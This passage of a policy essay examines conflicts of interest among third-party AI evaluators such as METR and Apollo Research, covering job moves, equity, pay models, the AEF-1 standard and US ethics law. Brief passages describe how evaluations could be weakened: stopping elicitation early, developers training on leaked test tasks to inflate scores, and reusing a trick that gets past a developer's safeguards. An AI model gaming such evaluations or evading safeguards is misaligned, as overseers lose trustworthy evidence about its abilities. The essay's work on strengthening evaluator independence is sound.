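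Confidentiality duties, which can last for years, limit what a former employee can do for an evaluator. Suppose Mara, the hypothetical researcher who went from an evaluator to Northlake and back, reads a Northlake safety report and remembers an internal experiment that undermines it. She may not be free to tell her new colleagues. She can suggest that they ask Northlake a general question, but a question that is too specific could reveal what she knows. Northlake could solve this by giving her written permission to speak, or by giving the whole team the same access to its records.

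Her knowledge of particular models and safeguards will go out of date as the company replaces them, perhaps within months. Her sense of how the company makes decisions, and of whom to ask about a missing result, will probably last longer. A long cooling-off period would therefore make her less useful to the evaluator, because some of the knowledge it hired her for would go out of date while it waited.

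Friendships and grievances can outlast a job, and leaving can strengthen either. Benton wrote warmly about his former colleagues, many of whom he described as terrified by the risks of the systems they were building. He vouched for the sincerity of his former manager, Evan Hubinger, who has put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Benton may have been right about all of them, but if one of them later told METR that a safeguard worked, he would find it harder than a stranger would to treat that as an unsupported claim.

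People also keep a company's way of thinking when they leave. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a developer. After two years at UK AISI, he called this "a bad take" and attributed it, uncharitably, to his "AI lab blinders". He now thought that safety teams inside companies choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outside researchers could contribute far more than he had assumed. Irving had no reason to report his earlier belief as a conflict of interest when he joined AISI, because he thought it was true.

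## How could a job move change what an evaluator reports?

A tie to a developer matters only if it changes a decision during an evaluation, and different ties affect different decisions. Some could make a report too lenient or let problems go unreported, while others could make it too harsh or improve it. Nobody can tell from a CV which effect will be strongest.

### How findings could become softer or weaker

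Someone who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it, even if the developer has offered nothing and doesn't know they want a job. Elicitation, when testers try to draw out a model's full abilities, is probably the easiest stage at which to favor the developer, because stopping early can look like good sense. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for people who can quickly spot the part of the work that yields most of the result, and then do that part. Evaluators need this skill, but a tester who would rather not find a dangerous ability could use it to stop a day too soon, perhaps without noticing why. Hoping for a job could also affect whether a tester grades a disagreement as minor or significant, though a colleague can read that draft and object.

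Equity kept from a former job at a developer would matter most when an evaluator decides on a report's conclusion. One more minor disagreement is unlikely to change the company's value, but a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold could delay its release. At OpenAI the financial risk used to be more direct. According to an account posted by Willison (2024), former employees who broke their exit agreement by criticising the company could lose all the equity they had earned, probably worth millions of dollars. A former employee who wrote a harsh report might therefore have lost that equity, whatever happened to the share price.

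Trust in former colleagues would affect an evaluation earlier, when the evaluator asks the developer for information. In METR's 2025 review, Anthropic's first answer about training was reassuring. If a reviewer had once worked with the person who gave it, they might have accepted it, with no thought of money or a job. People who move to a developer can have the same effect on the colleagues they leave behind. Suppose Mara, the hypothetical researcher who left an evaluator for Northlake, now answers that evaluator's questionnaires on Northlake's behalf. Her old teammates know she is careful, so they may check her answers less than they would a stranger's. None of them has changed jobs, so checking only their own CVs would not reveal the connection.

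An evaluator might also keep quiet to protect its access to models, both when it agrees with the developer on what can be made public and when journalists ask for its opinion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few companies, which control the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor may think future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. This pressure affects the whole organisation even if nobody changes jobs, but a researcher who hopes to join the developer has a personal reason to agree when colleagues suggest saying less.

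It is hard to tell whether someone who says nothing critical is holding back a criticism or has none. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay about the company's exit agreements, described what would be good evidence that an agreement had kept someone quiet. Someone in a position of trust would have to judge OpenAI and would say something bland. It would later emerge that they probably knew something bad and kept quiet because of the agreement, even though ordinary confidentiality would have let them speak. Outsiders will seldom have that much information.

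A departing evaluator can also take test designs to the developer. If the developer knows the tasks or how the evaluator scores them, it can train a model on similar ones, raising the model's score on the next evaluation by more than its real ability improves. This can happen unintentionally, since a new employee may build the kind of test they know. How much a departing evaluator could reveal depends on how much is already public. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examined 35 of the 46 families of tasks that METR took from its HCAST collection for the original time-horizon measure. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks whose solutions were not public.

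Someone who left METR could reveal more about its newer work, which includes a second version of the time horizon and tests of how easily people can monitor a model. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, partly to limit what any one insider knows, though the people who design a test necessarily know it well. Some of this transfer of knowledge is welcome. METR (2026) lists among its achievements that several leading companies are building evaluation teams inspired by its work.

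Losing experienced staff can limit which tests an evaluator is able to run, and who can check them, before an evaluation starts. METR had only 35 people when Business Insider interviewed Barnes in the summer of 2026. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of that interview, she said METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. In its job advertisement, METR acknowledges that it can't yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require. A departure can reduce this capacity further even if nobody's judgement is impaired. Recusal can't solve that problem and may leave the team even shorter of people.

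### How findings could become harsher or better

Hoping for a job at a developer can also make an evaluator more rigorous. A published evaluation is a work sample, and a developer hiring safety staff will probably be more impressed by a tester who found the hidden source code than by one who missed it. METR wants evaluators who read closely and can spot bugs in transcripts, and a developer's own safety team presumably does too. This incentive is strongest during testing and analysis, where an evaluator's skill is most visible.

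Who does the hiring may also matter. The head of a safety team may admire a report that delayed a product, while the people responsible for the product do not. An ambitious tester has good reason to be thorough if the safety team chooses its own recruits, but less reason if senior executives can block an appointment. Researchers have looked for both effects among auditors, rating analysts and bank examiners.

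A former developer employee may also know what to ask for, because they know which internal records a company usually keeps. They may recognise an assurance that sounds specific but commits the company to very little, and confidentiality duties don't stop them from noticing that an answer is incomplete. This knowledge helps most when the evaluator sends its questions and when it considers whether a proposed redaction is reasonable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators working inside developers, says that excluding everyone with earlier connections to a developer would probably be impractical and undesirable.

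A grievance would matter most when the team grades disagreements and words the conclusion. An evaluator who was angry when they left a developer might read an ambiguous result in the worst way, or treat an honest mistake as concealment. One with no grievance might do the same to prove they are no longer loyal to the company. An unfounded alarm is a wrong finding even if its harshness makes the evaluator look independent, and it may make a developer less willing to give the next evaluator access.

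### What a harsh report could cost its author

The size of the temptation depends partly on pay. Reports that METR pays up to about half a million dollars originate from the Business Insider interview. 金融界 reports a top salary of $503,000, which matches the top of the $286,000 to $503,000 range METR advertised for an evaluator. That maximum is a poor guide to what a typical employee earns. For an infrastructure engineer, METR advertised $285,548 to $428,581.

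Pay at developers is harder to establish. In 2024, a commenter on Adam Scholl's essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* estimated Anthropic's offers to similar staff at about $550,000, without giving the share in equity. Both estimates are more than a year old.

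If the 2024 estimate is about right, the cash part of a developer's pay was only $270,000 to $300,000, near the bottom of METR's current range. METR's *Careers* also describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. The pay gap therefore seems to be mostly equity, which METR can't offer because it is a nonprofit.

This example uses those pay figures, but the other numbers are invented. Let W be how much more a developer job is worth to an evaluator than her current job, and let d be how much a harsh report lowers her chance of getting it. A harsh report then costs her d × W on average.

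Suppose Mara is still in her first job at the evaluator and earns $400,000 a year, near the middle of METR's range. Northlake would pay her $850,000 a year, and she would expect to stay for two years. Ignoring tax, W is 2 × $450,000, or $900,000. If a harsh report would reduce her chance of getting the job from 40% to 30%, d is 0.1 and the report costs her $90,000 in expected pay. If Northlake would pay only $550,000 a year, W is $300,000 and the report costs her $30,000.

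Now suppose she doesn't want a job at Northlake but owns $200,000 of its shares, and the report would lower the company's value by 1%. She would lose $2,000.

| What Mara has at stake | Effect of a harsh report | Result for her |
|---|---|---|
| A job paying $850,000 | Her chance falls by 10 percentage points | Loses $90,000 |
| A job paying $550,000 | Her chance falls by 10 percentage points | Loses $30,000 |
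| Shares worth $200,000 | Their value falls by 1% | Loses $2,000 |
| A job paying $850,000 | Her chance rises by 5 percentage points | Gains $45,000 |

On these numbers, forbidding Mara to hold shares would remove a $2,000 incentive and leave a $90,000 one. She would need $9 million of shares for a 1% fall in their value to cost her as much as the damage to her job prospects. But some early employees of developers may hold that much, and a report that delayed an important model might lower the company's value by more than 1%. If it fell by 10%, she would need only $900,000 of shares to lose the same amount.

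A harsh report may annoy Northlake, which lowers Mara's chance of a job, but it may also show how good she is, which raises it. In the last row of the table, annoyance takes off 10 percentage points and evidence of skill adds 15, so d is minus 0.05 and the report is worth $45,000 to her. d is negative whenever the gain from showing skill exceeds the loss from annoyance, which is more likely when the evidence in the report is strong and the person hiring can judge it. A rival developer might also be impressed, which would offset some of the loss even if Northlake took offence.

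The chance of exposure matters too. Suppose later tests have a 5% chance of revealing that Mara softened her report, and exposure would cost her $2 million in future earnings. Softening the report would then cost her $100,000 on average, slightly more than the $90,000 it protects. An evaluator can raise the chance of exposure by publishing enough detail for others to check the work.

W also includes benefits other than pay, such as better data or more interesting colleagues. Kwa said money was not the largest factor in his move. For someone who would never accept the job, W is effectively zero, so they would lose effectively nothing by writing a harsh report.

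### Should people who assess a developer's safety hold its equity?

Scholl (2024) objected in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that developers pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people responsible for raising an alarm could lose huge sums by doing so. He proposed paying them in cash.

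The argument resumed when Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led research on AI risk, to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He was never a third-party evaluator, and the argument was mostly about developers' own staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimated at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. Scholl asked why he was nevertheless comfortable taking equity, when he might one day judge further training or deployment unsafe.

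Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it, though a cash salary can also discourage people from making trouble. But he did not want to turn down that much money lightly. He wanted to be able to donate some of it, and he also considered his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

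He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff gave up their equity, with no increase in cash pay, he wrote, their jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money. Scholl's proposal avoids this if the company makes up the difference. One commenter estimated that this would cost about $600 million a year for a thousand staff, and another replied that only a small fraction of those staff work on evaluations.

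Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee with equity, thought his shares had a tiny effect on his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about them when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He expected to be biased far more by his social surroundings, his secure, high-status job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings. Another participant in the discussion replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and Thomas agreed that outsiders could reasonably doubt him. It is plausible that social pressure biases him more than equity does, but companies should still deal with both, especially since they can change how they pay someone much more easily than who that person's friends are.

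There is also a case for giving assessors equity. An employee who holds shares and calls for a costly delay is visibly acting against her own interests, so colleagues who would also lose money may find her easier to trust. One commenter called this the strongest objection to Scholl's proposal but still favoured cash. Another replied that a company should act on the assessed risk, regardless of how loyal the assessor seems or what she stands to lose by giving the warning. Holding shares also does less for her credibility outside the company, because some people assume that warnings of catastrophe are good for an AI company's business.

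Most of the arguments for letting an assessor hold equity in the developer don't apply when she works for a third-party evaluator. She doesn't need the developer's staff to see her as one of them, and a ban wouldn't cut her salary because her employer doesn't pay her in the developer's shares. A ban would be a problem for people who still hold shares from an earlier job and may not be able to sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts in the field own such equity. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, but that other team members be allowed to keep theirs if they disclose it.

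## What do evaluation organisations' conflict-of-interest rules say?

METR, Apollo Research and the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI) have written rules on conflicts of interest. The rules differ most in what happens to a researcher who has a tie to the developer. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in the developer from the evaluation. METR asks whether an outsider who knew about the tie would trust the assessment less. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, relies mainly on disclosure.

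Apollo's published rules and AEF-1 cover owning shares in a developer more clearly than hoping to work there, although the job can be worth far more to the researcher.

### METR's outsider test

In the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to disclosing unmitigated conflicts. The summary links to the full policy, which includes a test for deciding whether a conflict matters. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* while arguing that evaluators are too close to the AI industry.

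To apply METR's conflict-of-interest rule, someone there writes down the full details of any potential conflicts among the staff working on a risk assessment, and what those staff contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

The test clearly covers the people who run the experiments and write the report, but it is less clear whether it covers board members or managers who negotiate access to the model without seeing any results. Kelly had that sort of indirect influence over OpenAI and Anthropic when she ran the American institute.

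METR's test depends on how an outsider would react to the details of a tie, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden ones. Shares, a partner's job, a former employer and an upcoming job interview are all potential conflicts. A researcher with $500 of a developer's shares has the same kind of tie as one with $5 million, but few readers would mind the $500. A job that ended ten years ago would probably worry them less than one that ended last month.

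The seriousness of a conflict of interest also depends on what the researcher contributed. A researcher who owns shares in the developer has little chance to affect the finding by spending an afternoon repairing a server, but could change the headline number severalfold by deciding how to count cheating attempts, as the three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed.

Small conflicts can add up, because the question is whether readers can trust the whole assessment. Most readers would probably accept one former employee of the developer among six people working on a report, but many would not accept five, even though no individual's tie is any stronger. A rule that considered each person separately could pass all five.

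The test can also apply to ties to a competitor. If Mara, the hypothetical researcher, owned Northlake shares, a reader who knew this would have good reason to place less trust in her report on Northlake's rival.

Its main weakness is that METR has to imagine how an outsider would react. The people making that judgement are the researcher's colleagues. They may like her, and they are used to a small field in which many people have worked together. A tie that seems ordinary to them might startle a journalist or a member of a parliamentary committee.

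METR's summary doesn't make clear whether readers will be told about a tie if METR concludes that the outsider wouldn't mind it. Readers may therefore have to rely on METR's own judgement of how much the tie would affect their trust. The test also depends on staff reporting their ties.

Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole field. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all of them. He asks whether people would accept the same arrangement for oil or tobacco companies. The question is reasonable, but it goes beyond the test he quotes, which concerns the ties of staff working on one assessment. Donors' interests belong under an evaluator's funding rules.

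### Apollo's four rules

Apollo Research published four rules in November 2025 and described them as some details of an internal policy. Only one is about individuals, and it requires Apollo to recuse anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating that organisation.

Once Apollo decides that a researcher has a financial interest, it takes them off the evaluation. Unlike METR's test, this rule leaves no room to argue that the researcher's role was small. A fixed rule is easier for staff to follow and for colleagues to check, and it avoids awkward conversations about whether a particular person can be trusted. However, Apollo may lose its best tester over a holding that would never have influenced her.

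The published rules don't define "financial interest", and much depends on the definition. Vested shares, which the holder has fully earned, surely count. A husband's shares probably should too, since the couple would gain together. A signed offer of a job at $850,000 a year is a financial interest in any ordinary sense, but an interview is only a chance of such an offer, and a plan to apply next summer is vaguer still. Apollo also doesn't say who decides what counts.

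A former job stops being a financial interest once the person has no shares, deferred pay or other money tied to the company. Under the published rules, someone with no such ties could leave a developer and start evaluating it for Apollo the next working day. The rules don't cover any loyalty or resentment the person may feel towards the developer, or a close friendship with someone on its safety team.

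The recusal applies only to "that specific evaluation" of the organisation in which the person has an interest. As written, Mara could keep her Northlake shares and evaluate Northlake's rival. METR's looser test handles this case better because it doesn't specify which company the tie has to be with.

The other three rules bind Apollo as a company. Two are about money, and the third commits Apollo to refusing work that would misrepresent its research or results. If a client wants to quote one reassuring sentence from a mixed report, a researcher could cite this published rule in objecting, rather than rely on her own opinion.

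None of the four rules requires Apollo to tell readers that it has recused someone, or that someone on the team has a tie that falls short of a financial interest.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard on independence, access and transparency to which METR staff contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, names three early adopters of AEF-1: METR; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave; and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

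The standard includes a checklist about the evaluation and the people who carried it out. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes its main conditions on independence and looks for ways around them. These include that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

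The checklist's employment question is narrower than that second condition. It covers only people who work on the evaluation and for the developer or one of its direct competitors at the same time. Including competitors is an improvement on Apollo's recusal rule. But people can truthfully answer no if they left the developer last week, finished a consulting contract there last month, or have signed an offer to start there next week. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

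Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025, and METR credited him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of his recent employment in the report's AEF-1 checklist. A rule requiring disclosure of employment in the previous 48 months would have put it there. Disclosure would not have shown that his work was biased, but it would have let readers judge for themselves whether his knowledge of OpenAI was an advantage.

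Bak-Coleman also reports that one of the evaluators on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's answer of no to the employment question was accurate, because nobody on the team worked for Anthropic at the time. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so METR seems to have told readers about them even though the question didn't cover them.

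This suggests that the gap is more in the checklist than in the standard as a whole. A job offer from the company under evaluation is clearly a potential conflict, and an evaluator who took the general condition seriously would disclose it. But people tend to answer only the specific questions on a form. An evaluator who wanted to hide an interview could answer the employment question truthfully and leave others to decide whether the general condition covered the interview.

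Bak-Coleman illustrates the point with a hypothetical evaluator who co-founded the company he is now evaluating. Before leaving, he gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. The charity that funds his evaluation organisation belongs to one of the company's investors. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity equal to what he gave away. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

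AEF-1 appears to cover direct shareholdings by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, which would normally exclude an adult sister. Any list of relatives will leave some out, so it would be sensible to also ask evaluators about shares they have given away. The obvious reason to give shares to a relative shortly before an evaluation is to avoid declaring them.

Ownership by a competitor is a harder case because AEF-1's condition on control covers only the developer under evaluation. OpenAI could in principle control an organisation that assesses Anthropic without breaching that condition, though the evaluator would still have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator that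 works inside the company it assesses. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic still owns its stake or has any control over Goodfire.

For comparison, he cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which jointly write guidelines for treating heart disease. They count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. The member may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator could let a researcher with a tie explain how a system works, while colleagues grade the disagreements and write the conclusion.

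Some of his criticisms are weaker. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 or so pages with the roughly one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. He also calls the evaluations clearly captured, but gaps in a questionnaire are not evidence that any finding was wrong. His complaint that almost all of the standard's 39 references are specific to AI is stronger, because medical journals had already worked out how far back to ask about a former job.

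### Who may pay an evaluator

METR and Apollo have opposite rules on taking money from developers. METR takes none, and it also refuses donations from developers' staff, including donations made at a frontier developer employee's direction. This presumably covers an employee who has already put money into a charitable fund and then asks the fund to give it to METR. Without the rule on directed donations, an Anthropic researcher could support METR this way even though METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and METR could truthfully say that the money came from a charity.

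METR's stated rule doesn't mention former employees or outside investors. Somebody who left a developer last year with a large shareholding could apparently donate, as could a fund manager who owns part of the company. Bak-Coleman's argument about billionaires is strongest here. He also criticises AEF-1 for not requiring evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Donors can affect which projects an evaluator can start and how many people it can hire, though they are unlikely to know, let alone influence, how a tester scores a particular run. An evaluator could easily ask its largest donors what they own.

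METR's funders include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates many of the same models. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

Developers give METR free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use of their models. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for an evaluation are hard to object to, since nobody can test a model without running it. Tokens for engineering are more like a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or write more of its own code. METR calls the quantity significant but gives no figure on its About page, so it's hard to know how much it would harm METR if a developer took offence at a report and stopped supplying them.

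Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. It wants evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries, and until other arrangements look promising, it generally charges clients a fair market price. The fee can't depend on the outcome of the work. Outside these contracts, Apollo refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Including expected clients stops a developer from giving Apollo a grant a few months before requesting its first evaluation.

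A rule about the terms of the current contract can't prevent an evaluator from losing the next one over a harsh report. If a developer pays Apollo $500,000 whether the report is favourable or harsh, the fee is not contingent on the result. But if a harsh report leads the developer to hire someone else next year, Apollo still loses $500,000. Apollo's owners would bear that loss, and so might its staff if the company had to cut jobs.

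In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation and calls for funding mechanisms that would give evaluators confidence that their money will continue after an unflattering report. It also sets conditions for any organisation embedded in a developer: developers should not own or govern it, and it should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no reward that depends on its findings.

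The Forum's condition about other business is stricter than Apollo's rule on grants and investments. If a developer became a large customer for Apollo's monitoring tool, Apollo could follow all four of its published rules and still not meet the Forum's condition.

### What departing staff may take with them

When someone leaves an evaluator for a developer, confidentiality rules may be the only limit on what they can bring to the new job. METR's public description of its confidentiality measures is mostly about preventing leaks by current staff. METR trains new recruits individually, using mock questioning to practise deflecting sensitive questions. It records and reviews slips and near misses. It also warns staff not to forecast on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside knowledge.

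For each evaluation of an unreleased model, METR makes a separate private copy of its code, and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. A researcher who never worked on Northlake's models should therefore know little about them when she leaves. METR shares its own methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. So a typical departing employee probably knows more about how METR tests models than about any developer's secrets.

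The description doesn't cover what former staff may say or do, though METR has a process for removing people's access to its systems. Employment contracts and METR's agreements with developers may well bind people after they leave, but a duty not to disclose information is different from a duty not to use it. For example, a tester might find a trick that gets past OpenAI's safeguards, then join Anthropic and be asked to test similar safeguards. She could try that trick first without telling anyone that it worked on OpenAI's.

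METR also limits how its current staff talk about developers. They may comment only on the basis of public information and should make specific points rather than sweeping ones. A researcher may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but should avoid saying that no company is close to some capability, except in official communications. These limits protect access and probably prevent some careless remarks. They also mean that a staff member who thinks a conflicted colleague softened a report would usually have to complain inside METR, because the evidence would be confidential.

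### How the rules compare

METR's column below covers its public summary and the outsider test, but its full policy may have more specific rules. Apollo's column covers its four published rules, and its internal policy may add to them.

| Subject | METR | Apollo Research | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff equity | No fixed limit in the summary; outsider test applies | Recusal from that evaluation | Disclosure as a potential conflict |
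| Household equity | Outsider test applies | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "financial interest" | Appears to cover a spouse, partner or dependant |
| Past employer | Outsider test applies | Silent, unless a financial interest remains | No specific question about past jobs |
| Job-seeking | Outsider test applies | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "financial interest" | No specific question about offers or interviews |
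| Limits after leaving | None in the summary | Silent | Employment question covers only current jobs |
| Publication of conflicts | Unmitigated conflicts, in the report | Silent | Potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
| Enforcement | No enforcer or penalty in the summary | Silent | Voluntary adoption |

The table leaves out Epoch AI, AVERI, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that works on AI control) and Irregular (a company that tests the security of AI models). These organisations may have their own policies. Brundage, who runs AVERI, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, as did the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. All three signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit their employers.

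The rules are weakest on enforcement. Neither METR's summary nor Apollo's four rules identify anyone outside the organisation who checks whether staff have declared their ties, or describe what happens to someone who hides one. For now, an undeclared job interview is most likely to come to light when the researcher gets the job. The Forum's letter calls for conditions like those in AEF-1 to become increasingly standardised and enforced, which implies that much of the enforcement is not yet in place.

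### A researcher with shares and an interview

Suppose Mara is back at the evaluator and owns vested Northlake shares worth $200,000. She has an interview at Northlake next Wednesday. Northlake's new model arrives on Friday, and the team wants her to lead the elicitation because she knows the company well.

If her employer used METR's test, a colleague would record the shares, the interview and her proposed role. A reasonable outsider would almost certainly trust the result less, so her employer would have to address the conflict. It could take her off the project. It could also let her suggest tests while someone else decides when to stop testing and what the results mean, though an outsider might still object to that. If her employer judged that the conflict remained, it would have to disclose it in the report.

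Apollo's rule settles the case more quickly. Her shares give her a financial interest in Northlake, so she is excluded from that evaluation, and nobody needs to discuss the interview. Readers might never learn that she was considered for the work.

Under AEF-1, the evaluator would answer no to the employment question, because Mara doesn't work for Northlake or a competitor. It should still disclose her shares and her interview under the general condition. If it does, the conditions Bak-Coleman quotes would not stop her from leading the elicitation. METR has adopted AEF-1 alongside its own policy, so an evaluator in METR's position would have to comply with both.

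Northlake might also exclude Mara, even if her employer's policy allowed her to take part. Anthropic's condition is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. If Northlake adopted that condition and applied it to individuals, Mara would be ineligible.

Suppose an evaluator's employee offers to sell her shares in the developer so that she can stay on the project. Selling before she knows anything about the model removes that conflict of interest. But if she has already seen how the model performs, selling would mean trading on confidential information and could be illegal. An evaluator that wants staff to sell their shares therefore has to ask about them before giving staff access to the model.

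Selling her stake in the developer doesn't remove the conflict created by the evaluator's job interview there. METR's test would probably still keep her away from the important decisions, since few outsiders would be comfortable with a tester who hopes to join the company next month. Apollo would have to decide whether an interview is a financial interest. If it decided that it wasn't, she could evaluate the developer's model, attend the interview and help write the conclusion, all in the same week.

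In the last version, Mara has no shares in Northlake and no interview there when she evaluates the model. Northlake's recruiter writes to her two days after the report comes out, and she starts work there a month later. She would have passed both METR's test and Apollo's recusal rule, because she had no conflict of interest during the evaluation. Neither METR's summary nor Apollo's published rules require her to wait before taking the job, or anyone to re-examine the report after she leaves.

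## What does the law require of government evaluators and statutory auditors?

Staff at CAISI, the American government's institute, are federal employees, so a tester there who keeps assessing a developer's model while negotiating a job with that developer may be committing a crime, whereas a tester at METR or Apollo who hides a job interview with a developer breaks an employer's rule. The federal ethics laws that apply to CAISI's staff are much older than AI evaluation. They strictly limit what officials may work on while they have a tie to a company, but do little to stop them joining it afterwards.

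British and EU officials face more checks when they leave their jobs. Private auditors will have legal duties too, because Illinois will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors from 2028.

### Financial interests in American law

Federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. 208) bans officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter when they know it will directly and predictably affect their financial interests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), the ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, any organisation the official serves as a director or employee, and any company with which the official is negotiating a job. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI, so the law probably required Christiano to recuse himself from OpenAI matters once he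 joined the Foundation's board.

A job offer can itself be a financial interest, a point that Apollo's published rules leave open.

Whether the ban applies depends on what the official does, much as with METR's outsider test. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire, because that is peripheral to the case. But a single act can count as substantial participation if it is important enough, and supervising someone else's work counts as taking part. The ban would probably cover a CAISI manager who approved an evaluation's conclusion, even if she had run none of the tests.

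It is less certain that an evaluation has a "direct and predictable" effect on a developer's value. Testing is voluntary, and a tester could argue that any loss depends on what the developer and its customers do with the result. The regulation excludes effects that depend on speculative events. But it requires only a real possibility of an effect, however small the sum, and a finding that a model is dangerous could easily delay its release. An ethics official would probably advise the tester to step aside.

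An agency can also grant a waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the interest. No waiver, court ruling or prosecution involving a government AI evaluator is publicly known in the United States, Britain or the EU, so outsiders cannot see how officials apply the rules to model testing.

American law handles ties to a competitor better than Apollo's recusal rule does. In another of the regulation's examples, a member of a drug advisory committee owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of a rival lung cancer drug. She may take part only because her holding is below the $25,000 limit for companies that are affected by a matter but not parties to it. By the same reasoning, Mara's $200,000 of Northlake shares could keep her from testing a rival's model if she worked for CAISI. The financial link is weaker than in the drug example, though, because approving a drug affects a competitor's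 sales more predictably than testing a model does.

### Listed and unlisted shares

The limit is lower for shares in the company under assessment. Officials may ignore holdings worth up to $15,000 in total across all the companies involved, including those of a spouse and minor children. If a husband and wife each own $8,000 of stock in the same company, they are over the limit. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000.

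This exemption covers only publicly traded shares, meaning those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and traded on an exchange. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent) have long been listed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. Shares in Anthropic and OpenAI can qualify only once they are registered and trading.

A CAISI tester could therefore own $14,000 of Alphabet stock and still test Google's Gemini models. But if she owned $500 of unlisted shares in another developer, she could not test its models unless she sold the shares or got a waiver. The $500 holding would probably pass METR's test. The federal rule is easier to apply, presumably because anyone can look up the price of a listed share.

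A tester with $10,000 of a company's shares could become eligible to assess it when it goes public, though her incentive would not have changed. Many former employees would own too much stock to qualify. A tester who starts below the limit also has to watch the share price, since a rise could put her over it. In the regulation's example, an official's stock rises to $17,500 while he is monitoring the company's contract, and he must stop monitoring it, get a waiver or sell the excess.

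The rules are looser for investment funds. An official can own any amount of a diversified fund that invests in a developer, and up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on the affected industry.

The government can ease the burden of selling more than a private evaluator can. An official directed to sell may be able to defer the tax if she gets a certificate before the sale and reinvests in diversified funds or government bonds. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2022 Summary of Ethics Rules for Prospective Employees* (2022), staff who sell an asset to avoid a conflict may not then buy similar ones, such as shares in other companies in the same industry. For example, someone who sold OpenAI shares to join CAISI couldn't reinvest the money in Anthropic.

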